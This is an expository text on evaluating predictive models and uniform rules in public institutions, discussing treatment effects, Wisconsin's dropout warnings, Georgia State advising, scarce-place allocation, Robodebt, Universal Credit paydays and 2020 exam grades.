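A school district can choose the right target variable, accurately predict which students will drop out, and still not keep any of them in school. For the predictions to help, they must identify students whom staff would otherwise have missed, staff must act on the predictions, and the school must have help to offer that works for the students who receive it. If any of these conditions is not met, the graduation rate may not change, however accurate the model is. Yet institutions often adopt predictive models on the assumption that knowing who is at risk is enough to help them.

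### Judging a prediction as a change of policy

An *intervention* is what an institution does for or to a person after a prediction, such as tutoring, detention or an inspection. Liu and colleagues argue that deploying a predictive model changes who gets the intervention. They therefore treat deployment as a policy change, which evaluators should judge by its effect on people's outcomes.

Accuracy tests on past records cannot measure that effect. Nobody makes a decision during such a test, so a good result shows only that the model can predict what happened under the old policy. Evaluators also need to know what the institution would do without the model. Liu and colleagues call this the *bureaucratic counterfactual*, a term they take from Johnson and Zhang. It is often a simple rule about which categories of people come first. If a school's counsellors already call in every student who misses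 ten days, a model that flags the same students adds nothing.

Some notation makes the argument more precise. Let Y(0) be 1 if a student would drop out without help and 0 otherwise, and let Y(1) be the same for that student with help. For students with recorded characteristics x,

risk = E[Y(0) | x]

treatment effect = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x],

where E is the average over all such students. A *treatment effect* is the difference an intervention makes to a person's outcome, compared with no intervention. Here it is the fall in the chance of dropping out.

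Many models in use estimate neither quantity, because their developers train them on all past records, including those of people who received help. Suppose a school has always tutored students who fail mathematics, and most of them go on to graduate. Failing mathematics will then look fairly harmless in the school's records. If the school starts tutoring only the students the model rates as high-risk, those who most depended on tutoring may lose it. Risk scores can also be too high, as when a court's model is trained on data that predate reforms that made people less likely to reoffend. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, call these scores "zombie predictions".

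### Who is at risk and who can be helped

Suppose a district has 100 places in a tutoring programme and two groups of at least 100 students each. It knows every student's risk exactly.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Dropouts prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Group B | 50% | 30% | 20 |

Choosing students by risk gives every place to group A and prevents two dropouts, while choosing by treatment effect gives every place to group B and prevents 20. The students in group A may be working full time to support their families, which tutoring would not change, whereas those in group B have fallen behind in one or two subjects. As with the clinic that predicted costs perfectly, predicting risk more accurately would not help.

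If help removed the same share of everyone's risk, say a fifth, the students with the highest risk would also gain the most, so choosing by risk and choosing by benefit would select the same students. In the example, however, help removes about 2% of group A's risk and 40% of group B's. A district that ranks students by risk is therefore assuming that help benefits higher-risk students more, and it can test this assumption.

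An American programme for unemployed people scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to draw benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Black and others, who built a better model of benefit duration than other states had used. Black and others found that predicted duration was in general unrelated to how much the services helped, contrary to the assumption that claimants with high scores would benefit more.

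In Cook County, Illinois, the assumption held only in part. For a time the county used risk scores to recommend *supervised release*, which lets defendants go home before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision prevented somewhat more missed hearings among riskier defendants. But they also estimated that its average effect was considerably larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. A cut-off based on risk would therefore miss some defendants for whom supervision made a large difference and include others for whom it made little. Liu and colleagues consider these estimates too limited to settle the county's policy.

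Choosing students by treatment effect is also difficult, because nobody can observe the same student both with and without tutoring. A district has to estimate the effect by comparing students, ideally in a randomised trial. Effects in social programmes are often close to zero, and differences in effect between groups are even harder to detect. A district that ranks students by a poor estimate may be ranking them largely by chance.

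Choosing by risk also has a moral case behind it, since many people think those in the worst position should come first. Liu and colleagues accept this as a reason but want institutions to state it openly instead of presenting the choice as efficient. The moral case is weaker when the help barely works for the people at greatest risk. Group A has a strong claim on the district's resources, but a programme that lowers a student's risk from 90% to 88% does little to meet that claim. The district would do better to look for a different kind of help for these students.

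### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it estimates how likely each public school student in grades 5 to 8 is to graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student, such as test scores, attendance and family income. It then labels the student low, moderate or high risk. High school counsellors mainly use the labels to decide which new students need attention first. The state recommends starting with the high-risk group but does not require it.

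*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 eighth-grade students. The system sorted students by risk well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk students. But the scores generally underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for white students. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, white students scored about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that strictly followed the ranking would have helped white students before equally at-risk students of other races, although one of the system's aims was to reduce racial gaps in graduation.

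The researchers measured the effect on graduation with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's score and gave the high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A student who scored 0.75 was therefore labelled high risk, and a student who scored 0.76 was labelled moderate risk. Students this close to the cut-off are nearly alike, so a gap in graduation rates between the two groups is probably due to the label and whatever help came with it.

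Students just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just outside it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points. The estimate for the moderate-risk label was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The study therefore did not establish whether the system worked. A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison also covers only the label's effect near the cut-off, so it would not detect a benefit to students with much lower scores.

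Unused scores cannot fully explain the uncertain result, because the analysis included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. But schools also had to help the students it identified, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may have lacked the guidance and resources to do so effectively. They also cite a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in the Midwest, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

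The researchers then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything in the records and another on only facts about schools and districts, such as a school's size and average test scores. Each model flagged the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. 61% of the students flagged by the full model graduated, compared with 68% of those flagged by the school-level model. Wisconsin is so segregated by income that a student's school is enough to predict most of what the full model can. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

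Perdomo and colleagues conclude that targeting by school would work as well as targeting with the full model. This conclusion depends on assuming that help adds the same amount, say five points, to the chances of any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If so, helping the students flagged by the school-level model, who have a 68% chance of graduating on time, does as much good as helping those flagged by the full model, who have a 61% chance. But helping students with an 85% chance would do just as much good, so the assumption itself removes most of the value of ranking students. If help instead removes a fixed share of each student's risk, the full model does about a fifth better, because 39% of the students it flags would fail to graduate on time, compared with 32% for the school-level model. The researchers found no sign that the effect varied between groups of students,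 but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

Even so, the school-level model identified a group of students about three times as likely as the average student not to graduate on time, without using any personal data. It also suits interventions that can't be targeted at individual students, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told the technology news site The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable". Its main weakness is that it misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students in the test data were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The researchers also warn against applying their findings to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

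### The advising trial at Georgia State

The strongest evidence that prediction-assisted support can work comes from Georgia State University. In 2016, it and ten other large public universities began a randomised trial with more than 10,000 students who had low incomes or whose parents had not completed college. Half received only the usual advising. The other half also had a dedicated adviser, who helped them plan their degrees and received alerts when students went off course. Most of these advisers had no more than 150 students each at the start. *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, Ithaka S+R's independent evaluation, found that 68% of the Georgia State students with dedicated advisers had graduated after six years, compared with 61% of those there who received only the usual advising.

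Liu and colleagues cite this seven-point gain alongside the weak result from Wisconsin, but the true effects in the two studies could be the same size, even if only the Georgia State estimate was precise enough to exclude zero. The 95% confidence interval for Georgia State runs from roughly 1 to 13 points, which overlaps most of the Wisconsin interval.

Only Georgia State had a significant increase in graduation. Across all 11 universities, 70% of students graduated in both groups. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a summary by one of the study's funders, describes the trial as well conducted, so poor research methods are an unlikely explanation. Chance is more plausible. If the advising had no effect anywhere, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of the 11 universities would show a gap, in either direction, as statistically strong as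 Georgia State's. But a real effect was more likely at Georgia State than anywhere else, because it had developed the programme and was the only university to run it for all six years.

Georgia State and Wisconsin differed most in what happened after a warning. Wisconsin gave schools a label once a year and let them decide how to respond. At Georgia State, each student had an adviser whose job was to respond to alerts, which arrived early enough to change a course or degree plan.

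The other ten universities are a better comparison because they tried to run the same programme. Eight kept each student's existing adviser and added a second one, which confused students and caused friction between advisers. Some had no working alert system in the first half of the trial, and others had systems that made advisers search for warnings themselves. Six universities had lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year. All ten stopped the programme after three years, and the pandemic then disrupted the rest of the students' time at university.

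Georgia State had a single adviser for each student, but so did one other university, which saw no gain. Ithaka S+R reports that Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, and attributes the university's gain to the quality of its alerts and student support. Better predictions may have contributed, but the trial cannot show how much because it did not vary the alerts separately from the advising. Georgia State's comparison group also received data-based advising and early outreach, though less intensively, so the trial mainly measured the effect of more advising.

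The effect at Georgia State was also very uneven. Among Black students, the graduation rate was 55% without the programme and 70% with it. Among other students, it was 68% without it and 69% with it. The group at greater risk therefore benefited more, the reverse of the tutoring example. Choosing students by risk would have worked fairly well. Black students averaged about 23 contacts with advisers over four years, compared with 21 for other students. Ithaka S+R suggests that this extra advising partly explains their larger gain, but the difference seems too small to explain much of a 15-point increase.

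### When there are too few places

So far the number of places has been fixed, and the question has been who should get them. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine how changing that number affects people's chances of getting a place. They start with ranked allocation, in which an agency sorts people into categories and serves the categories in order until it runs out of places.

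Let B be the number of places and n(i) the number of people in category i, where category 1 has the highest priority. Let S(i) = n(1) + ... + n(i), the number of people in the first i categories, with S(0) = 0. The chance that a person in category i gets a place is

P(i) = 1 if S(i) ≤ B

P(i) = (B − S(i−1)) / n(i) if S(i−1) < B < S(i)

P(i) = 0 if S(i−1) ≥ B.

The second line applies to the category in which the places run out. Moon and Guha assume everyone in that category has the same chance.

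Suppose 40 people have high priority and 60 have lower priority. With 50 places, all 40 high-priority people get one, and the other 60 people each have a 10/60 chance, or about 17%, of getting one of the remaining ten. If a 20% budget cut reduces the number of places to 40, every high-priority person still gets a place, but no lower-priority person does.

Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places. If w(i) is the weight of category i and W is the sum of all the weights, a person's chance is

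P(i) = min(1, w(i) · B / (n(i) · W)).

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the high-priority group gets 35 of 50 places or 28 of 40.

| | 50 places | 40 places |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked: high priority | 100% | 100% |
| Ranked: lower priority | 17% | 0% |
| Weighted: high priority | 87.5% | 70% |
| Weighted: lower priority | 25% | 20% |

Both groups now bear part of the cut, and a high-priority person is still 3.5 times as likely to get a place as a lower-priority person. But when there are only 40 places, 12 high-priority people go without one.

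Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the treatment effect. Suppose the agency has ranked people by risk, and a place lowers the chance of a bad outcome by two percentage points for high-priority people and by 20 for the rest, as in the tutoring example. With 40 places, ranked allocation prevents 0.8 bad outcomes on average, while weighted allocation prevents about 3. If the effects were reversed, ranked allocation would prevent 8 and weighted allocation about 5.8. Weighted allocation therefore gives some protection against ranking people by the wrong quantity.

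Moon and Guha are more concerned with inequality between groups that cut across the categories. They took data on the shelter population of a large North American city and assumed that families had priority over single adults for permanent housing. Refugees were more likely than others to be in families. With housing for only 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would get a place. Refugees would therefore have a 26% better chance, although officials might consider the gap of about one percentage point small. Weighted allocation reduced the refugees' advantage from 26% to 13%.

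The paper argues that the ratio better reflects how people experience the process than the gap in percentage points does. Its calculation cannot test this, and ratios can mislead when everyone's chances are poor. If one group's chance is 1% and another's is 0.1%, the first is ten times as likely to get a place, but nearly everyone in both groups will not get one, and more housing would help them more than a different ranking would.

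### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spend may therefore have to choose between improving its model and serving more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, offer a way to compare the two. They consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off people in a population and can screen only some of it. They measure success by the share of the worst-off whom it finds, and define

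prediction-access ratio = (gain from screening slightly more people) / (gain from slightly better predictions).

The ratio compares the benefit of a small increase, such as 0.01, in the fraction of the population screened with the benefit of an equal increase in R², which measures prediction quality as the fraction of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. If the ratio is 2, screening more people finds twice as many additional worst-off people as improving the model, so it is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much.

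In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency screens no more people than that group contains. Better prediction is worth more when R² is near 0 or 1. Most agencies are between these extremes, but one that chooses people at random gains a great deal from even a crude model, and one with a nearly perfect model and enough capacity can gain from removing the last errors.

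A test of the method used German employment records. A model trained to predict how long people would stay unemployed achieved an R² of 0.15, which is typical for social outcomes. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The model found 28% of these when it screened a tenth of jobseekers and 56% when it screened a quarter. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper was only 1% to 8% less successful than the full model at finding the worst-off, so an office could use the tree and spend the savings on more caseworkers.

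This method counts the people an agency finds but, like a risk score, does not measure whether the agency can help them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an offer of job advice but not for a child protection investigation. An agency whose support doesn't work should improve the support before it spends more on screening or prediction.

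In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) generalise the question that arose in Wisconsin. In their model, people belong to units such as schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods, and a planner can use either individual predictions or unit averages to decide who gets help. Individual predictions do better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. If most at-risk students attend a few schools, a district with little money can spend all of it there. Individual predictions become more useful once the district can afford to reach schools where only a few students need help.

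This result cannot hold when predictions are free and perfect, because a planner who knew exactly how much each person would benefit could never do worse by using that knowledge. The result matters because real predictions contain errors and cost money. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the model to planners with limited data, including those whose data is limited to protect privacy.

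Waiting for better predictions can do harm too. A school district can learn more about its students by observing them for longer, but some may drop out in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) analyses a planner who collects observations over time. Predictions about individuals become more accurate, yet the ranking of people by need can become worse on average, and the planner may do less good. The main cause is inequality. In the paper's simulations, a large budget can also make it better to act early.

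### When a prediction is enough

For some decisions, an accurate prediction is enough to settle what to do. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer described such cases in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). In their example, which Liu and colleagues retell, a person decides in the morning whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella keeps them dry if it rains and does nothing if it doesn't, and taking it doesn't affect the weather.

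Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of 1 and getting wet is a nuisance of 5. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home brings an average nuisance of 5p, so a person should take it whenever p is above 0.2. They need a forecast but no experiment, because their decision does not affect whether it rains and they already know what the umbrella does in either case. A drug, however, is meant to change the patient's outcome, so a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know by how much.

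Institutions face many umbrella problems, in which they need only a good forecast to decide what to do. For example, a bus company fits snow chains when snow is forecast, and a hospital calls in extra nurses when it expects more patients. In these cases a more accurate model usually leads to better decisions, and the institution already has the evidence of a treatment effect that critics demand.

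Accurate predictions about people can also be almost all an institution needs if the intervention is powerful enough. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on a *sufficient action*, one that improves the outcome for everyone who receives it, whatever their circumstances. If such an action exists, the institution only has to find the people who need it. In their example from Los Angeles County, researchers used records from several public services to predict who was about to become homeless, so that outreach workers could offer them a substantial sum of money. Prediction may be enough there if the money prevents homelessness for almost everyone who would otherwise lose their home. Whether it does depends on the treatment effect, which the accuracy of the predictions does not measure.

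## What happens when averages and fixed periods decide individual cases?

Institutions can make decisions on a false assumption without using machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a year's income by the number of fortnights to estimate fortnightly income. Britain's Universal Credit adds up whatever pay arrives within a month. In England in 2020, the exam regulator gave each school a set of grades that resembled its earlier results. Officials chose these rules, and a clerk could have calculated a Robodebt debt or a Universal Credit award by hand. The rules are roughly right for large groups or long periods, but they failed many people whose pay or ability did not follow the pattern.

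### Robodebt and the even year

Australian law ties benefits to what a person actually earns or receives in each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. It took a person's income over a longer period, often a financial year, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Beach (2026) describes this method, known as *income averaging*, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment on compensation.

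Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Under a simplified benefit rule, she gets A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits and correctly receives 13 × 600 = A$7,800. Averaging her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$500 in each. At that income, her benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × 400 = A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over the 13 fortnights. The calculation therefore produces a debt of A$2,600 that she does not owe.

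Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If she had claimed all year, the rule would have given her A$600 in the fortnights without work and A$150 in the others, a total of A$9,750. Averaging gives 26 × A$400 = A$10,400, so the department would appear to have underpaid her by A$650. Averaging is sure to give the right answer only if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. A scheme that checks only for overpayments will tend to pick out the errors that count against the recipient.

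Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. Many benefit recipients are in these groups, so the assumption was least reliable for the people the department applied it to.

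The department asked people to explain any discrepancy. If they gave too little information, it based a debt on the averaged figure, which it could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Its checks went back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people had to account for earnings from several years earlier. According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

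Robodebt's official goal was to recover overpayments from people who had misreported their income. The government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Collecting money that nobody owed would have looked like a saving in the budget, but it did not serve the official goal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

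In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. The assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight caused the false debts, because the same calculation using their actual fortnightly pay would not have produced them. But that assumption does not explain why the government kept the scheme for more than four years.

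A first settlement in 2021 paid victims about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then released documents that supported a new claim, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No trial tested this claim. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says that payments should begin before the end of 2026 and will not count as income for people on benefits.

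### Universal Credit and the early payday

Universal Credit supports people on low incomes, whether or not they work. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates each award over an *assessment period* of one month, which starts on the day of the month when the person first became entitled. The government chose months partly because about 75% of employees received wages monthly. For these employees, the modelling assumption is that each assessment period contains one month's pay. But when a payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday, most employers pay early.

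In the main Court of Appeal judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, Rose (2020) works through the 2018 calendar for a claimant whose assessment period starts on the last day of each month, which is also her payday. 30 June was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday 29 June. The period from 31 May to 29 June therefore contained two salaries, and the next one, from 30 June to 30 July, contained none. Over the year, she would have had three periods with two salaries and four with none.

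In 2020 the award for a parent with earnings E was

award = M − 0.63 · max(0, E − W),

with a minimum of zero. M is the most she could receive, and W is the *work allowance*, the amount she could earn before her award began to fall. For a parent who also received help with housing costs, W was £292. Suppose M is £950 and she earns £800 a month.

| | One salary in each period | Two salaries, then none |
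|---|---|---|
| First award | £630 | £126 |
| Second award | £630 | £950 |
| Total | £1,260 | £1,076 |

The early payday costs her £184, which is 63% of the £292 work allowance, because she has no earnings in the second period to set the allowance against and cannot carry it over. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady and one of four mothers who brought the case, had the same dates. At the 2018 allowance of £192, losing four allowances would have cost her about £484, close to the £500 a year she mentioned in her evidence.

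Some people gain from the same error. If the claimant earns £1,500 a month, her awards for two ordinary periods total £378. If both salaries fall in one period, she gets nothing for that period and £950 for the next, leaving aside separate rules on surplus earnings. She gains because an award cannot fall below zero, however much she earns.

Even claimants who lost no money overall had trouble with the timing. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, received awards ranging from £55 to over £1,000. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used food banks. Universal Credit was meant to encourage work, but Claire Woods turned down a promotion and put off a career in the National Health Service, which pays staff on the last working day of the month. She took less skilled jobs with different paydays instead.

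Incorrectly reported paydays may also have contributed. The tax authority's guidance told employers who paid early to report the normal payday. If they had done so, workers whose contracts set payday as the last day of the month would have avoided the problem. Workers whose contracts specified the last working day could still have been affected, because the early date was their normal payday.

The Court of Appeal agreed with the department that the regulations required it to count pay when it arrived. A lower court had read them more flexibly, but Rose thought that reading would force officials to decide which month every bonus, commission or late payment belonged to. She nevertheless ruled that the department's refusal to make an exception for early paydays was irrational, which is very hard to establish in law. The other two judges agreed. The problem was predictable, recurred for as long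 as a person claimed, and might affect 85,000 claimants, and it worked against the purpose of the benefit.

From 16 November 2020, new regulations allowed the Department for Work and Pensions to move a monthly salary into another assessment period. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) says that the aim was to count only one monthly salary from an employer in each period, and that the problem affected fewer than 1% of working claimants. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) record that staff would initially move the payments by hand and that the regulations did not apply to earlier months. Officials also conceded that some people might receive less once the department separated their salaries.

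The change left out people paid every four weeks. They receive 13 payments a year, so one assessment period each year contains two payments, and their award for that period drops sharply. But they normally have some earnings in every period, so they keep all their work allowances. Committee members asked why the department had not smoothed these awards too, and officials answered that the judgment did not cover them. A later case helped at least one claimant with earlier months. The Upper Tribunal (2023) set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to remake them.

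### Exam grades from a school's past

When schools closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to select students. The government wanted pupils to receive the grades they would probably have achieved, but it also wanted the national distribution of grades to be similar to other years. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to design a method that did both.

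Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes a model that predicted how many of each grade a school's pupils would get in each subject. The model took the grades of earlier pupils at the school and adjusted them for differences between those pupils' previous attainment and that of the 2020 pupils. Teachers gave each pupil a predicted grade and ranked the pupils in each subject, and the exam boards assigned the model's grades in rank order.

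Suppose the model predicts two As, eight Bs and ten Cs for a class of 20. The two highest-ranked pupils get an A and the next eight get a B. If four pupils would have earned an A in the exam, the third and fourth still get a B. For a class this size with enough past results, the teacher's predicted grades don't affect the number of As.

The model assumes that a school's pupils will do about as well as earlier pupils there with similar previous attainment. Ofqual tested this on 2019 results and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual grade. This accuracy is good for a national statistic but less reassuring for a pupil whose university place depends on a single grade.

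Another of Ofqual's tests shows that the assumption left out some schools' unusually good and bad years. In English language at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at about 16, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than they would have under the model. Ofqual took the smaller changes under the model as a sign that it would not widen gaps between social groups. But they also mean that the model would put pupils in a school's unusually good year at a disadvantage.

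Small classes needed a different rule, because a few past results say little about the next pupil. Let n be the number of pupils this year and h the number in the past results. Ofqual combined them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

N = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/h).

If N was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If N was above 15, the model alone set the grade distribution. Between 5 and 15, the distribution was a weighted average, with a weight of (15 − N)/10 on the teachers' distribution and the remaining weight on the model's. For a class of eight with 24 past results, N is 12, so the teachers' weight is 0.3. If the teachers predict that 50% of the class will get an A and the model predicts 20%, the final share of As is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29%.

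Relying more on teachers' grades for small classes was a sensible response to weak statistics, but it favoured those classes because teachers were usually optimistic. Ofqual foresaw this and considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep the national total steady. It decided that this would be unfair to their pupils and accepted some grade inflation instead. In the 2019 data, about 18% of A-level entries came from classes with an N of 15 or less. Schools Week's *A level results 2020 private schools see biggest boost in top grades* (2020) reported fears that large state colleges would do worse than private schools, where small classes are more common.

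Results came out on 13 August. Schools Week's *A level results 2020 top grades up by 2.4 percentage points* (2020) reports that 58.7% of A-level grades matched the teachers' predictions. The model had therefore changed about 41%, mostly downwards. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) shows that 27.6% of grades were A or A*, the top two, compared with 25.2% in 2019 and 37.7% under the teachers' predictions.

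The government abandoned the calculated grades in England on 17 August, after similar reversals in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Pupils received their teachers' grades unless the calculated ones were higher. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) attributes the public's loss of confidence partly to a perception that poorer pupils had lost out. The regulators had compared whole groups of pupils and found that the gaps between them did not widen. But hardly anyone had reviewed individual results before publication, though it was predictable that some pupils' grades would fall far below their teachers' predictions.

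There was also a fairness argument for protecting the national distribution. If one school's teachers predict generously and another's predict strictly, equally able pupils get different grades. The model reduced that unfairness, and the reversal brought much of it back. Whittaker reported in Schools Week that private schools still had the largest rise in top grades after the reversal, which suggests that the small-class rule was not the only source of their advantage. Without exams, Ofqual could not both keep national results stable and give each pupil the grade they deserved. Stable results required it to overrule many teachers, and it could not tell which of their pupils deserved the higher grade.

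### The case for uniform rules

Administrators have good reasons to prefer a simple rule, even when they know it will misjudge some people. For Universal Credit, the department argued that automation saves money that can go to claimants and lets awards respond to changes within days. Claimants also don't have to report their wages, because employers supply the figures. Ofqual had to produce grades for up to 157 qualifications, and it compared its adjustments to how exam boards already moderate teachers' coursework marking. In both cases, individual judgement would have been slower and probably less consistent.

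Judges accept much of this argument. Lord Justice Underhill, who sat with Rose, wrote that a workable benefit system may need *bright-line rules*, which apply the same test to everyone, and that courts should not strike down such a rule merely because it is hard on some people. Rose took a similar principle from a dispute over criminal defence lawyers' fees. The court there had accepted a crude measure of a case's difficulty because underpayment in some cases could offset overpayment in others.

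Relying on averages works best when the gains and losses reach the same person. A law firm takes many cases, so its fees can even out over time. But pupils take fewer than three A levels on average, and a pupil wrongly marked down to a B is not helped when someone at another school is wrongly given an A. Universal Credit awards do partly even out for each claimant, because the award is low after a period with two paydays and high after a period with none. But claimants never get back the lost work allowance, and their rent is still due in the meantime.

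Cost is a stronger argument against exceptions, but the department's evidence on it was poor. One witness said that a new calculator would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million. The department also estimated that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. For 85,000 claimants, that comes to 127,500 hours, or about 80 full-time staff for a year, not counting further corrections when claimants change jobs. This is a real expense, but it is small compared with the £1.3 billion already spent on building the system. Rose thought that a program able to handle so many family circumstances should be able to recognise an early payday, since the dates of weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* takes its title from Rose's remark that earlier amendments had caused no such upset.

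The three systems also differed in who had to notice that a person did not fit the rule.

| System | Who had to raise an exception | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The recipient, with evidence of past income | The averaged figure became a debt |
| Universal Credit, before November 2020 | Nobody could, because the rules had no exception for early paydays | The award stood |
| Universal Credit, since then | Staff, with the help of alerts, or the claimant | The award stands |
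| 2020 exam grades | Ofqual, for small classes; otherwise the school or pupil, after results day | The calculated grade stood |

Robodebt had the harshest arrangement of the three, because not responding counted against the recipient and the evidence could be years old. It was also the only one in which the institution already had repeated rulings against its method. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard disputes over benefits, rejected averaging in numerous cases, but each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the department went on using averaging for everyone else.

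An ordinary appeal was unlikely to help Universal Credit claimants, because the department had applied its regulations correctly. They had to challenge the regulations themselves, and the new rules came into force more than two and a half years after the first legal claims in April 2018. The exam regulators expected appeals to deal with errors in individual grades, but universities were filling their places as soon as the results came out. Pupils could also sit an exam in the autumn, which was too late for many of those places. Public protest led to changed grades in four days, for more pupils than separate appeals could have helped.

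The 2026 Robodebt settlement combines a uniform rule with individual assessment. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than they turned out to owe, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Like an average, a fixed payment ignores differences between individuals, but anyone eligible for one can instead submit evidence and ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Beach expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028.

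## What happens when people respond to the algorithm?

Front-line staff had little say in the results of the Robodebt and exam-grade calculations. With most risk scores, staff have much more say, because a judge or caseworker sees the score and then decides what to do. *Discretion* is this freedom to follow, adjust or ignore an algorithm's output. An institution that adopts a score usually assumes that staff will use their discretion as the designers intended. It also assumes that people and events will follow the same patterns as in the training data, even though decisions based on the score may change those patterns.

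### A fairness guarantee in a judge's hands

Suppose a risk score recommends releasing 60 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its vendor guarantees that the groups' release rates will differ by no more than five percentage points. The judges detain everyone with a high score. They follow nine in ten of the release recommendations for the first group, but only six in ten for the second. They therefore release 54 people from the first group and 36 from the second, a gap of 18 points, even though the recommended release rates were equal.

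A gap between the two groups can appear without any prejudice, for example if judges ignore the score whenever the charge is serious and the second group faces more serious charges. Selbst and colleagues, whose framing trap covers such cases, add that a judge who departs from the score can in effect shift the tool's threshold. A guarantee that the vendor calculated for one threshold may not hold at another.

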